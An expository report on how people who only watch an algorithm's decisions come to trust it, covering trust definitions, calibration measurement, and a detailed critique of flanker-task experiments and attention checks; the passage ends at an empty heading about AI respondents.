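# Trust in algorithms that people watch but do not use

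## What does it mean to trust an algorithm one only watches?

People judge many algorithms that they never use. They see a program's forecasts, diagnoses or classifications, perhaps learn whether these were correct, and form a view of how much the program deserves trust. Research on trust in machines began with operators, such as pilots and plant controllers, who had to decide when to rely on their equipment. In this report, an observer is someone who watches an algorithm's decisions and judges it without using its output to do the task.

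Hurricane forecasting gives observers an unusually public record. In June 2025 Google DeepMind opened Weather Lab, a website that shows its AI models' cyclone predictions beside those of conventional, physics-based models. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) offered more than two years of past predictions for download and cautioned that the live ones "are not official warnings". Anyone can therefore compare a model's predicted tracks with the real ones over a season, while still relying on the national weather service for every practical decision. In October 2026 the DeepMind model did well at predicting where Hurricane Isaias would make landfall, but less well at predicting its strength. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that the model placed the landfall on the western Florida Panhandle from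 the start, while conventional models first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana. The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center are users of the model because they blend its output into their official forecasts. Someone who follows Weather Lab from a town far inland is an observer. If that person says "I trust it", they may mean that the model is usually right, or they may be making the separate claim that they would leave home based on its forecast.

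### An attitude and a behaviour

A common starting point is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written when the typical machine was an autopilot or a process controller. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The hurricane watcher might believe that the model's last several tracks were close to the storms' actual paths. Trust is the favourable attitude that grows out of such beliefs. The watcher might then intend to go by the model next time, and act on that intention by boarding up the windows because its track runs over the house.

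Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that chain, means letting the algorithm's output determine what one does, for instance by following its advice or staking money on it. Either trust or reliance can exist without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. A person may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Their review of experiments on AI advice cites evidence that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on advice appropriately, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

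Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and a few identify it with the risky act itself. Under the latter definition, nobody can trust an algorithm merely by watching it. Defining trust as an attitude avoids this problem and also affects how trust should be measured. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that an attitude calls for questionnaire scales and that behaviour captures it less well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, also describe behavioural and physiological measures, but most of the behaviours they list, such as complying with advice or delegating a decision, require a person to use the algorithm. Observation-only studies, in which people form trust by watching the algorithm without using it, therefore rely mainly on the trust rating, a self-reported score of how far a person trusts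 the algorithm to do its task.

Some definitions of trust require vulnerability, and people who only watch an algorithm may not be vulnerable to its errors. Lee and See hold that trust does not come into play where a person depends on the agent for none of their goals. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes risk a prerequisite for trust and requires that the person see the bad outcome as both possible and undesirable. Its example is a loan officer with an AI-produced credit score, who stands to lose if the applicant defaults. A volunteer who watches a program sort arrows in a laboratory loses nothing when it errs. A strict reader could conclude that the volunteer's rating measures an expectation of competence, which is narrower than trust.

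That reading is probably correct, but it is less damaging than it might seem. Expected competence is a large part of what people mean by trusting a machine, and experimenters often ask about exactly that. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) asked participants how far they trusted an algorithm's "ability to correctly identify the target". A high rating is good evidence that a participant has a high opinion of the algorithm, but much weaker evidence that the same person would hand it a decision in which they had something to lose.

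Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Someone who only watches an algorithm's record learns about its performance and often little else, and Lee and See say that trust with only one basis can be volatile. Jacovi and colleagues call trust extrinsic when it comes from an AI's outward behaviour and intrinsic when it comes from reasoning the person can follow. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros that the DeepMind model makes forecasters a little uncomfortable because they like to know why an answer is right.

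### Reputation, reliability and the cases one happens to see

Reliability is the share of cases the algorithm gets right. Credibility is how good others say it is before the observer sees it work. De Visser and colleagues use the words in roughly this way, with credibility meaning expected performance and reliability meaning actual performance.

The hurricane case involves both credibility and reliability. When Google DeepMind launched Weather Lab, it announced that its model's five-day track predictions for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than those of the leading physics-based ensemble. That announcement gave the model credibility with newcomers to the site, and the storms since then have provided evidence about its reliability. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that, in the season up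 to early September, the model beat all other publicly available guidance on storm tracks. It also beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

People who watch an algorithm can't observe its reliability directly. They see its observed accuracy, the share of correct decisions in the cases they watched, which can differ considerably from its reliability over a short record. If its errors are independent, an algorithm with a reliability of 60% will still get eight or more out of ten cases right about one time in six. An observer who rated it highly after such a run would not be making a reasoning error. Over 160 cases, the standard error falls to about four percentage points, so a 60% algorithm will almost never appear to be 80% reliable. Researchers who want to know how well people use what they see should therefore compare each rating with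 the record the observer saw, as well as with the reliability set in advance.

### What a rating of 7 can show

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the algorithm's actual reliability. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, with the diagonal marking where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads people to misuse automation by relying on it where it fails. Points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes, and it is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. A person can have good resolution and bad calibration, for example by overrating every algorithm by the same margin.

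Suppose two algorithms do the same two-choice task, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. An observer watches both at length, then rates trust in the first as 7 and in the second as 4, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 9 ("completely"). The three-point gap shows resolution because the observer has distinguished the better algorithm from the worse, whereas ratings of 7 for both would have shown none.

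Researchers cannot read calibration directly from the ratings in the same way, because a 7 is not a percentage. They have to decide what probability of a correct decision each point on the scale represents, and there is more than one reasonable choice. If 0 means "never right" and 9 means "always right", a rating r corresponds to an accuracy of r/9. If 0 means "no better than guessing", which is 50% on a two-choice task, r corresponds to 0.5 + 0.5 × r/9.

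| Algorithm | Reliability | Rating | Implied accuracy if 0 means never right | Implied accuracy if 0 means guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 90% | 7 | 78% | 89% |
| Worse | 60% | 4 | 44% | 72% |

With the first mapping, the observer distrusts both algorithms, by 12 and 16 percentage points. With the second, their trust in the better algorithm is almost exactly right, and they overtrust the worse one by 12 points. The ratings give no reason to prefer either mapping, and the observer may have had neither in mind. The resolution also depends on the mapping, since a true difference of 30 points becomes 33 with the first and 17 with the second. Any mapping that rises with the rating will preserve the order of the two algorithms, but little else.

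The obvious remedy is to ask for a probability, such as how many of the next 100 cases the algorithm will get right, because the answer is in the same unit as reliability. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), many studies still use a vaguer measure, a single global self-report of trust, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability and changes as people learn. Researchers who study users can measure behavior instead. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how they typically vary a tool's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it, using the same procedure for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. This method doesn't work for observers, because they don't act on the algorithm's output.

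A single rating also can't show what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. In Lowry's tally, the DeepMind model did best at forecasting tracks but only matched the official forecast on intensity, where a different forecasting aid did best. An observer who must give "the model" one rating has to average the two. Jacovi and colleagues think any talk of trusting an AI should specify what the person trusts it to do, so they would want the question to name a task.

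### What an observer has and lacks

Some algorithms cannot be observed without being used. Lee and See argue that in most cases people must rely on automation for trust to grow, because otherwise they do not see how it behaves. An operator who runs a pump by hand, for example, learns nothing about its automatic controller. They make an exception for automation that gathers information, such as a system that highlights possible targets, since the operator can look at its output without acting on it. The same is true of a published forecast. In these cases observers have an advantage over users, because they can keep collecting evidence whatever they currently think. A user who loses trust may switch the algorithm off and then never see the evidence that could restore that trust.

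An observer has a record of the algorithm's decisions and sometimes the right answers to compare it with, but often no attempts of their own. This matters because, as Lee and See stress, people weigh trust in the machine against confidence in themselves. Someone who has never tried a task may have little idea whether 80% correct is impressive. Experimenters can let observers try the task themselves. De Visser and colleagues, for example, had participants alternate between doing a flanker task, a quick visual task with arrows, and watching algorithms do it.

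An observer also faces no consequences and cannot choose whether to follow or override the algorithm. Without that choice, they never have to judge whether a particular decision is wrong, which is the skill that appropriate reliance requires. A person could correctly believe that an algorithm is right 90% of the time and still be unable to identify the one case in ten where they should ignore it.

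### Four ways to set up the watching

In the simplest design, participants can easily see the algorithm's errors. If an arrow points left and the algorithm marks it as pointing right, anyone paying attention knows it erred. The flanker experiment uses this design. The experimenter knows what record each participant saw, provided the participant was looking, so a rating that departs from the record reflects how the person noticed and weighed the errors. But hardly anyone needs an algorithm for a task this easy, and an obvious mistake may affect trust more than a mistake on a hard problem.

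In many real tasks, observers can't immediately see whether an algorithm has made an error. For example, no one can tell whether a forecast of next week's landfall is right on the day it appears. Experimenters can deal with this through outcome feedback, which means showing observers the right answer after the algorithm has decided. Visitors to Weather Lab get similar feedback when they see what the storm does. Outcome feedback lets experimenters use hard tasks and still have a known record of the algorithm's performance. But it also requires more of observers, who have to remember the decision, connect it with the answer and, where errors come in degrees, decide how close is close enough.

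When a task is hard and there is no feedback, an observer cannot check whether an algorithm is right. A layperson watching a program label chest scans, for example, sees its decisions but cannot tell from them how accurate it is. Trust may still rise or fall, but it has to depend on credibility, the look of the output, or agreement with the observer's own guesses. If observers in such a study give similar ratings to a 90% accurate algorithm and a 60% accurate one, they have not been careless, because they had no usable information about accuracy.

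In the remaining design, people watch the algorithm, with or without a way to check it, and then choose whether to rely on it, by following it on new cases or betting money on it. They are then no longer only observers, and they take on the risk that a strict definition of trust requires, so only this design of the four can show whether an attitude formed by watching carries over into behaviour. De Visser and colleagues list the lack of such a choice among the limitations of their experiment. The choice is not a pure measure of trust either, because people may reject the algorithm if they think it is poor or if they think they are better. To tell these reasons apart, the experimenter also needs a trust rating and a measure of self-confidence.

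## How is an observation-only trust experiment run, and what did it find?

In the flanker experiment by de Visser and colleagues, people judged algorithms whose mistakes they could see. The researchers mainly wanted to find a brain signal that could measure trust without asking people about it, so participants wore electrode caps throughout. Participants also rated each algorithm several times, and those ratings show how an observer's trust responds to an algorithm's reputation and its record.

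### The task and the four algorithms

De Visser and colleagues used a modified version of the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced in 1974 using letters. In the modified version, a row of arrows flashes on a screen and the person presses a key to show which way the middle one points. On congruent trials, the arrows on either side point the same way as the middle one. On incongruent trials they point the opposite way, which makes people more likely to press the wrong key. The arrows appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants had 600 milliseconds to respond. They got 98% of congruent trials and 77% of incongruent trials right. Their wrong answers were about 47 milliseconds faster on average than their right ones.

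The experimenters told participants they would evaluate four algorithms on this task. They simulated the algorithms' performance, setting the share of correct answers in advance. Using a written script, reproduced in an appendix, they divided the algorithms into two classes. The two "expert-class" algorithms were versions of Flanker-GENIUS, supposedly an award-winning product of two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that drew on 15 years of research into how people do the flanker task. The two "novice-class" algorithms were versions of shape-DISCRIMINATE, described as a class project by eight undergraduates at a Midwestern technical college who had adapted a discarded code base. The experimenters called the expert algorithms "consistently dependable" and warned that the novice ones "occasionally malfunction and require human assistance".

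This cover story varied more than the programmers' prestige. Participants were told that the students had designed shape-DISCRIMINATE to tell simple shapes apart, such as triangles and squares, whereas Flanker-GENIUS could consistently detect the direction of flanker arrows. A participant might have expected little of shape-DISCRIMINATE because students wrote it, because it had bugs, or because it was meant for a different job. The experiment can't separate these reasons, so its "credibility" combines all three.

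Within each class, one algorithm was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, so only two of the four performed as described.

| Algorithm | Cover story | Reliability | Expected errors in 160 trials | Record fits the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 90% | Flanker-GENIUS | 90% | 16 | Yes |
| Expert 60% | Flanker-GENIUS | 60% | 64 | No |
| Novice 90% | shape-DISCRIMINATE | 90% | 16 | No |
| Novice 60% | shape-DISCRIMINATE | 60% | 64 | Yes |

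Crossing the two factors in this way lets researchers compare algorithms that have the same record but different reputations. The researchers kept about nine-tenths of the watched trials for their EEG analysis. In those trials, the records matched to the nearest percentage point, with both of the better algorithms right 90% of the time and both of the worse ones right 60% of the time.

### Eighteen blocks

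The experiment consisted of 18 blocks of 160 trials each. Participants did the task themselves for one block, watched algorithms do it for the next two, and repeated this cycle six times. They watched all four algorithms once before seeing any of them again, and watched each one three times in total. The order of the algorithms varied between participants.

During a watched block, only the middle arrow appeared on the screen. The experimenters told participants that the algorithm was still processing the hidden arrows on either side. Between 500 and 700 milliseconds after the arrow appeared, one of two small circles beneath it lit up to show the algorithm's choice. If the circle on the wrong side lit up, the algorithm had made an error. Participants got feedback on their own responses only during a short practice session, but they could notice the algorithm's errors without it. Every 8 to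 24 trials, participants had to say in a review trial whether the algorithm's last choice had been correct.

Each watched trial lasted about 1.6 seconds, so a block took a little over four minutes. Over the experiment, each participant watched 1,920 decisions, about 480 of them wrong, and did 960 trials without an algorithm's help.

After each block they watched, participants answered one question about their trust in the algorithm, on a scale from 0 to 9 adapted from Lee and Moray (1992). After each block they performed, they rated their own ability on the same scale.

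Twenty-one people aged 18 to 35 took part at George Mason University in Virginia, for money or course credit. The researchers dropped two of them because too little of their EEG recording was usable, though their trust ratings presumably were. This left 19 people.

### Reputation first, then the record

De Visser and colleagues analysed the trust ratings with an analysis of variance, which tests whether average ratings differ by more than chance would explain. Its main statistic, F, is the variation between conditions divided by the leftover variation, and is near 1 when there is no real difference. Ratings differed strongly between the four algorithms (F = 34.02, p < 0.001), and these differences changed over time (F = 8.94, p < 0.001). Average trust across all four did not change detectably over time (p = 0.731), which suggests that some algorithms gained about as much trust as others lost.

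According to de Visser and colleagues, the cover stories shaped participants' first ratings, but after one viewing of each algorithm the ratings followed performance. Participants lost trust in an expert algorithm that made 64 errors in four minutes and came to trust a student project that was right nine times out of ten, despite the reputations each started with. The researchers also looked for, but did not find, a "fall from grace", in which a poor algorithm with a high reputation ends up with even less trust than its record would explain.

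For both results, the article reports the degrees of freedom as 1 and 18. These two numbers determine how large F must be to count as significant. With 19 people, four algorithms and five time points, they should be 3 and 54 for the difference between algorithms and 12 and 216 for the change over time. This is probably a slip in the write-up. With 1 and 18 degrees of freedom, an F of 8.94 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, which the researchers do report for a very similar F in their EEG results. For the ratings, they report a p-value below 0.001, which fits 12 and 216. The finding is statistically significant either way.

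The analysis has five time points, which the article never defines. Participants watched each algorithm three times and rated it after each viewing, which accounts for only three. The other two ratings might have been taken after participants read the cover story but before they watched anything, and at the end of the experiment. That would fit the researchers' remark that the stories established credibility "initially", but they describe only ratings that followed a watched block.

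How quickly the cover story lost its effect depends on when participants first rated their trust. If they gave a rating before watching, it could reflect only the story, and the difference between expert and novice algorithms would have vanished by the end of the first block, after 160 decisions. That initial difference would also be rather weak evidence that anyone believed the story, since participants could simply have repeated what they had just read. If the earliest rating came after the first block, the story still influenced people who had already seen 16 or 64 errors, and its effect disappeared only after a second block. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) adopts the faster reading, in which trust followed performance alone after a single block.

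The statistical tests are also less specific than the researchers' conclusion. The researchers treated credibility and reliability as separate factors in the EEG analysis, but for the trust ratings they treated the four algorithms as four levels of one factor. A large F therefore means that the four ratings were not all the same, and the change over time means that the pattern among them shifted. Neither result isolates the effect of the cover story. The researchers base their claim that the story stopped mattering on the graph of average ratings, and they report no test of whether trust ratings still differed between expert and novice algorithms with equal records in the later rounds.

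They also write that participants worked out "the true objective performance of each algorithm". Ratings from 0 to 9 can't establish that, because they are not percentages. The ratings show that participants could tell the better algorithms from the worse ones (resolution), but not whether participants thought the better algorithms were right 90% of the time or 75%.

### A second team gets a similar result

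Stites and colleagues ran a close variant of the experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, with 24 employees whose average age was 40. They replaced the arrows with the letters S and H. Participants watched each of four simulated models for one block of 160 trials and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each block. Two of the models were right 60% of the time and two were right 90% of the time. In each pair, one model was equally accurate on both letters and the other was more accurate on one of them.

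Observers again trusted the more reliable models more. For the pair that handled both letters equally well, the effect of reliability was about as strong as in the earlier experiment (F = 38.4). Each model appeared only once, so this result confirms that observers can tell 90% reliability from 60% after a single block.

Stites and colleagues gave half the participants a true statement about which letter a model handled better, instead of a cover story about the programmers. The statement made no detectable difference to their later ratings. One model was 60% accurate overall but was right on 80% of one letter and 40% of the other. Participants trusted it more on its better letter whether or not they had been told about the difference. Advance information again seems to have added little to what people could see.

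That is a useful parallel to the fading of the cover story, but not a direct replication of it. A true description could have no effect on later ratings for a different reason than a false one, because people who believe a true description will end up with much the same opinion as people who ignore it. The comparison also had only 12 people per group. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large for the effect of a sentence of instructions.

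### Participants who also did the task

Participants in both experiments kept returning to the task themselves, so they were not pure observers. In the experiment by de Visser and colleagues, they were right 87% of the time overall, just below the better algorithms and far above the worse ones. A low rating for an algorithm that was right 60% of the time might therefore mean that participants thought it was often wrong, or that they thought they could do better.

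Participants rated their own ability six times, and these ratings might have helped to separate the explanations. If trust depends on comparison with oneself, people who were more confident in their own performance should have rated the same algorithm lower. The article does not analyse the self-ratings.

In the later experiment, Stites and colleagues gave participants a full second to respond, and their accuracy rose to 98% on congruent trials and 96% on incongruent ones. Participants were now clearly more accurate than even the 90% models, but they still trusted those models more than the 60% ones. So a better record can earn an algorithm more trust even when it is less accurate than the people watching it. Comparing the two experiments can't show whether participants' higher accuracy lowered their trust in all the models, because the experiments used different rating scales and different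 participants.

Doing the task could also have affected trust in the opposite direction. Someone who has just pressed the wrong key because of the flanking arrows knows how easy that mistake is and may forgive an algorithm for making it. But the watched blocks showed only the middle arrow, which made each of the algorithm's errors look like a failure at a trivial task. Finding out how much any of this mattered would require a comparison group that only watched.

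### An easy task and two levels of reliability

Participants could check every decision at a glance, which is close to ideal for learning how good an algorithm is. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that the flanker task was clear-cut, and think this may be why participants settled so quickly on the algorithms' real performance and why the story about the programmers had no lasting influence. They predict that credibility would be more likely to have a lasting effect in a harder task with noisier evidence, or if observers had more to attend to. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Their result shows only that a reputation faded when observers could easily see that it was wrong.

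However, they also cite a 2006 finding by Madhavan and colleagues that people lose more trust in automation when it fails at tasks they could easily have done themselves. An easy task may therefore make ratings harsher as well as better informed. If so, trust in the 60% algorithms was low partly because their mistakes looked foolish, and observers might have placed more trust in an algorithm with the same error rate on a difficult problem.

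Another limitation is that the experiment tested only two levels of reliability. De Visser and colleagues chose 90% and 60% so that the algorithms would differ clearly, the worse ones would still perform above chance, and the better ones would make enough errors to analyse. A 60% algorithm makes four times as many errors as a 90% one, so the difference is fairly easy to notice. The results don't show whether observers would distinguish 90% from 80%, or whether trust rises steadily with accuracy or drops sharply below some level that people find acceptable. The researchers recommend testing a wider range.

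Every participant also saw both kinds of algorithm, often one right after the other. A 60% algorithm probably looks worse next to a 90% one than it would alone, so the gap between their ratings may be partly a contrast effect. Each algorithm's reliability also stayed the same in all three rounds. Participants revised a reputation when it didn't fit the record, but they never had to notice a good algorithm getting worse or a bad one improving.

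### Nineteen people

De Visser and colleagues defend their small sample by saying that their effects were large, which "alleviates concerns of low power", and that they used statistical methods suited to small samples, such as mixed-effects models. But they used those models to relate brain responses to trust, not to compare the ratings of the four algorithms.

Their argument about large effects holds for reliability. The experiment produced an F of 34 with only 19 people, so it was evidently big enough to detect the difference between algorithms, and Stites and colleagues have since found a similar effect in a different group. The argument doesn't hold for the cover story, because there the finding is that an effect disappeared. With 19 people, a standard paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If reputation had still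 added, say, a third of a standard deviation to people's trust, the experiment would usually have missed it. There is therefore good evidence that the record came to matter much more than the story, but much weaker evidence that the story stopped mattering altogether. The same caution applies to the finding that there was no fall from grace.

Another difficulty is that asking people to reflect on how much they trust something can change how they see it, which the researchers themselves give as a reason to measure trust with EEG. Their participants knew from the start that they were there to evaluate algorithms, and they answered the same question about accuracy after every watched block. People who come across an algorithm's decisions in ordinary life are not prompted in this way, so they may keep believing its reputation for longer.

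### Nothing at stake

Participants in the experiment did not have to rely on an algorithm. De Visser and colleagues contrast this with baggage-screening experiments, in which people look for dangerous items themselves while an automated aid makes recommendations that they can follow or ignore. They say a full account of how trust becomes calibrated would need to cover observation, recommendations, and the consequences of following them.

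Researchers have since tried designs that give the observer a larger role. Choo and Nam, in *Detecting Human Trust Calibration in Automation*, gave 13 participants a set of simulated flight tasks from the US Air Force. Like de Visser and colleagues, they varied both reliability and credibility. According to Lu's *Classifier + EEG*, participants heard that expert or novice teams had developed the algorithms, then monitored four fluctuating dials and either counted the automation's failures or pressed a button to intervene. Counting failures is still observation, but being able to intervene gives a person some responsibility for what happens next.

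*Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, a 2025 conference abstract by Perez-Osorio, Steindel and colleagues, stays closer to the original task. Participants did the flanker task and watched an algorithm do it, either collecting points together with the algorithm or competing against it. Their brain responses tracked the algorithm's errors in both groups, and those competing responded faster and made fewer errors of their own. Sharing points gives people a reason to care whether the algorithm is right, which the 2018 participants lacked. But the abstract reports no trust ratings, and having points depend on an algorithm's performance is still different from choosing whether to rely on it.

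## What do review trials and attention checks show?

When someone doing the flanker task stops concentrating, their wrong answers show it. Someone who only watches an algorithm do the task gives no answers that could reveal a lapse. If their mind wanders for two minutes, they will still rate their trust at the end of the block, and that rating will look like any other.

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017), a review, reports that when automation turns people from performers into supervisors, they become less vigilant, understand less well what the system is doing, and rely too much on systems that are usually right. This over-reliance suggests that observers are most likely to stop watching when an algorithm is good, because it rarely does anything worth noticing. Participants in the flanker experiment watched arrows and circles for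 about 50 minutes in total.

The effect of a lapse in attention on trust depends on what the observer assumes about the decisions they missed. If they ignore those decisions, they judge the algorithm from a smaller sample, which makes their rating noisier but not systematically wrong. If they assume the algorithm was right whenever they noticed nothing amiss, they count the errors they missed as correct decisions. An observer who misses half the errors will then see a 60% accurate algorithm as 80% accurate and a 90% accurate one as 95% accurate. The difference between the two shrinks from 30 points to 15, and a researcher could mistake the observer's inattention for poor resolution.

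### How a review trial works

De Visser and colleagues used review trials to keep observers attentive. After every 8 to 24 ordinary trials, an asterisk appeared on the screen. The participant then pressed one key if the algorithm's last choice had been correct and another if it had been incorrect. The researchers varied the key assignment between participants and discarded answers that took less than 150 milliseconds or more than two seconds. Each block of 160 trials had eight of these prompts, for a total of 24 per algorithm and 96 over the experiment.

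The arrow had gone by the time the asterisk appeared, so someone who had been looking away could only guess. Participants also couldn't tell exactly when the next prompt would come. They could have learned that it never came within eight trials of the last one, but that would have given them only about 13 seconds when they could safely look away.

The article does not report how often participants answered these prompts correctly, and the researchers did not exclude anyone for answering them badly. The prompts may well have kept people watching, but readers cannot check this without the scores.

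### Passing without looking

The article does not report the scores, and a simple percentage would have been hard to interpret anyway. An observer who never looks at the screen and always answers "correct" will be right whenever the algorithm was. That observer would average 7.2 correct answers out of 8 with an algorithm that is 90% accurate, and 4.8 with one that is 60% accurate. With the more accurate algorithm, the chance of getting at least seven right is 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1 + 0.9⁸, or about 81%.

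The table compares four kinds of observer, assuming that a prompt is as likely to follow an error as any other decision. The half-attentive observer sees a random half of the trials and answers "correct" for the rest.

| Observer | Average score out of 8, 90% algorithm | Chance of 7 or more | Average score out of 8, 60% algorithm | Chance of 7 or more | Errors caught | Correct decisions called wrong |
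|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "correct" | 7.2 | 81% | 4.8 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 4.0 | 4% | 4.0 | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| Half-attentive | 7.6 | 94% | 6.4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sees everything | 8.0 | 100% | 8.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With the 90% algorithm, a pass mark of seven out of eight screens out people who guess at random but passes most of those who always answer "correct". Always answering "correct" would have given a score of about 75% over the whole experiment, which might look good when reported.

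The last two columns are more useful. Researchers should score how many of the algorithm's errors an observer catches separately from how many of its correct decisions the observer wrongly calls errors. They need both figures because someone who always answers "incorrect" catches every error. If they average the share of errors caught with the share of correct decisions recognised, anyone who answers without looking scores 50%, however reliable the algorithm is.

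Eight prompts are too few to score a single block in this way. With a 90% algorithm, an average of 0.8 prompts per block will follow an error, and 43% of blocks will have none that do. Even over all three blocks with the same algorithm, there is an 8% chance that no prompt follows an error. The four algorithms together give about 24 prompts that follow an error per participant, enough for a rough estimate of how attentive each person was. But about 19 of those come from the 60% algorithms, so the estimate would be a poor measure of attention to the better algorithms, where attention is more likely to lapse.

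An experimenter could fix this by placing half of the prompts after errors, so that a participant who always answered "correct" would score only 50%. But errors would then be far more common among the prompted trials than among all trials, which might make the algorithm seem worse than it is.

The missing scores weaken the main result of the flanker experiment only a little. Participants could not have told the 90% algorithms from the 60% ones without watching, and inattentive participants would probably have made the difference in trust smaller. The cover story's influence also faded, which suggests that most people were watching, since anyone who wasn't would have had little else to go on. The scores would matter more for explaining individual differences, because a participant who rated all four algorithms alike may have been forgiving of errors or may not have seen them.

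### Does checking change the trust?

In a review trial, the observer has to mark the algorithm's decision as correct or incorrect. Only one decision in 20 prompts a review, but any of them could, so a conscientious participant has to judge every decision. Without review trials, observers may notice fewer errors and may never have to explicitly call a decision incorrect. Ratings from an experiment with review trials therefore describe observers who know they may have to judge the algorithm's decisions at any moment.

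An older method is to have observers count errors. De Visser and colleagues adapted their design from a 2004 experiment in which participants watched another person do 800 trials of the flanker task and counted that person's mistakes. Counting covers every trial, and observers can't do it by always giving the same answer. But a total can be right by accident if an observer misses one error and imagines another. Counting also has observers compute the figure that their trust is meant to reflect. It probably interferes more than an occasional prompt does, because an observer who has just counted 64 errors in a block has little need to form an impression of the algorithm.

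Researchers can use brain recordings to check attention without interrupting the observer. Perez-Osorio and colleagues inferred that their participants attended to the algorithm because their brain activity responded to its errors. But an average response across a group can't show that every member was watching. If researchers also use the signal to measure trust, a weak response could mean either that the error didn't surprise the observer or that the observer didn't see it. The signal also can't simply replace a count of the errors observers notice. In *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of how pianists process their own and other people's wrong notes, the number of errors that observers perceived did not help to explain their brain responses.

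Trust ratings may have a similar side effect. De Visser and colleagues say that reflecting on trust can change it, though they cite no evidence. Their own participants rated an algorithm 12 times. In the online study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, laypeople judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin-lesion images. They rated their trust in each assessment, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, for a total of 45 ratings. Their average score on a 30-item trust questionnaire barely changed, from 3.93 before the task to 3.89 after it on a five-point scale.

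This result makes a large overall shift in trust unlikely, but it can't show how the ratings affected the second questionnaire, because every participant gave all 45. The three ratings of each case were also very highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). The researchers suggest that people may not reliably distinguish the three ideas. Another possibility is that participants tended to set the second and third sliders close to the first.

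The flanker experiments by Stites and colleagues are more reassuring. Participants rated each model only once, so observers evidently don't need repeated ratings to tell a good algorithm from a bad one. To find out whether repetition changes the level of trust, researchers could randomly assign some observers to rate an algorithm after every block and others to rate it only after the last. They could also randomly assign observers to sessions with or without review trials to find out what the prompts do.

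### Attention checks in online studies

Researchers who run studies online can't watch their participants, so they rely on attention checks, which are questions or tasks designed to detect people who are not paying attention or not reading. For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran two of their forecasting studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Before the survey began, people had to answer a question testing whether they had read the instructions. The software excluded 77 people from one study and 217 from the other for failing it. Another 70 and 187 left before making the choice the studies were about, and the final samples were 410 and 1,036. If these groups do not overlap, 14% and 15% of the people who started failed the check.

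In the skin-lesion study, which used data from October 2025, 97.6% of participants passed the checks, which may reflect attentive people or easy questions. The rate does not show that they were more attentive than the Mechanical Turk workers, because they came from a different recruitment company, Prolific, and answered different questions, including three attention checks and two comprehension checks. Two further questions about the task and the bonus could not lower the pass rate, because participants had to answer them correctly to continue.

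These checks also test a different kind of attention from a review trial. Someone can read the instructions carefully and then click through 15 forecasts without looking at how close they came. A review trial tests whether the observer saw the decision, but it only works if observers can recognise an error. If laypeople in the skin-lesion study had been asked whether the AI's last prediction was correct, their answers would mostly have measured their knowledge of skin cancer. For such tasks, it would be fairer to ask what the AI had predicted. The bonus in that study, for the participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy over the cases they saw, was another way to encourage attention to the predictions.

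### Who is left after the exclusions

Removing people who fail attention checks reduces noise in the data, but it can bias the sample. Those people may be tired, less fluent in the language or less interested in the subject, any of which may be related to how readily they trust an algorithm. The remaining participants then represent careful readers better than they represent the public.

Dietvorst and colleagues screened people before the survey began, so failing the check could not depend on which forecasts they would later see. Dropout is more of a concern, because about 15% of those who passed the check left during the survey, compared with about 2% or fewer in the same researchers' laboratory studies. In the first stage of the laboratory design, some groups sat through 15 forecasts while a control group skipped that stage. If the more tedious versions of a study drive away more of the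 impatient participants, the remaining groups will differ in patience as well as in what they saw.

Review trials can exclude more non-watchers from one group than from another. Suppose one group watches an algorithm that is right 90% of the time and another watches one that is right 60% of the time. In each group, a fifth of people never look and always answer "correct", while everyone else answers perfectly. A pass mark of seven out of eight then removes about 89% of the non-watchers from the 60% group but only 19% from the 90% group. Non-watchers will make up about 3% of those left in the 60% group and 17% in the 90% group, so any difference in trust between the groups will partly reflect who was left in them. Counting caught errors and false alarms separately avoids most of this problem.

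Someone can watch every trial and still misremember how many errors they saw, which is one way trust becomes badly calibrated. If observers are asked for the total at the end and those who are far off are excluded, the sample will look better calibrated than observers really are. It is safer to choose the exclusion rule in advance and report the results with and without the excluded participants.

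### When the respondent is an AI

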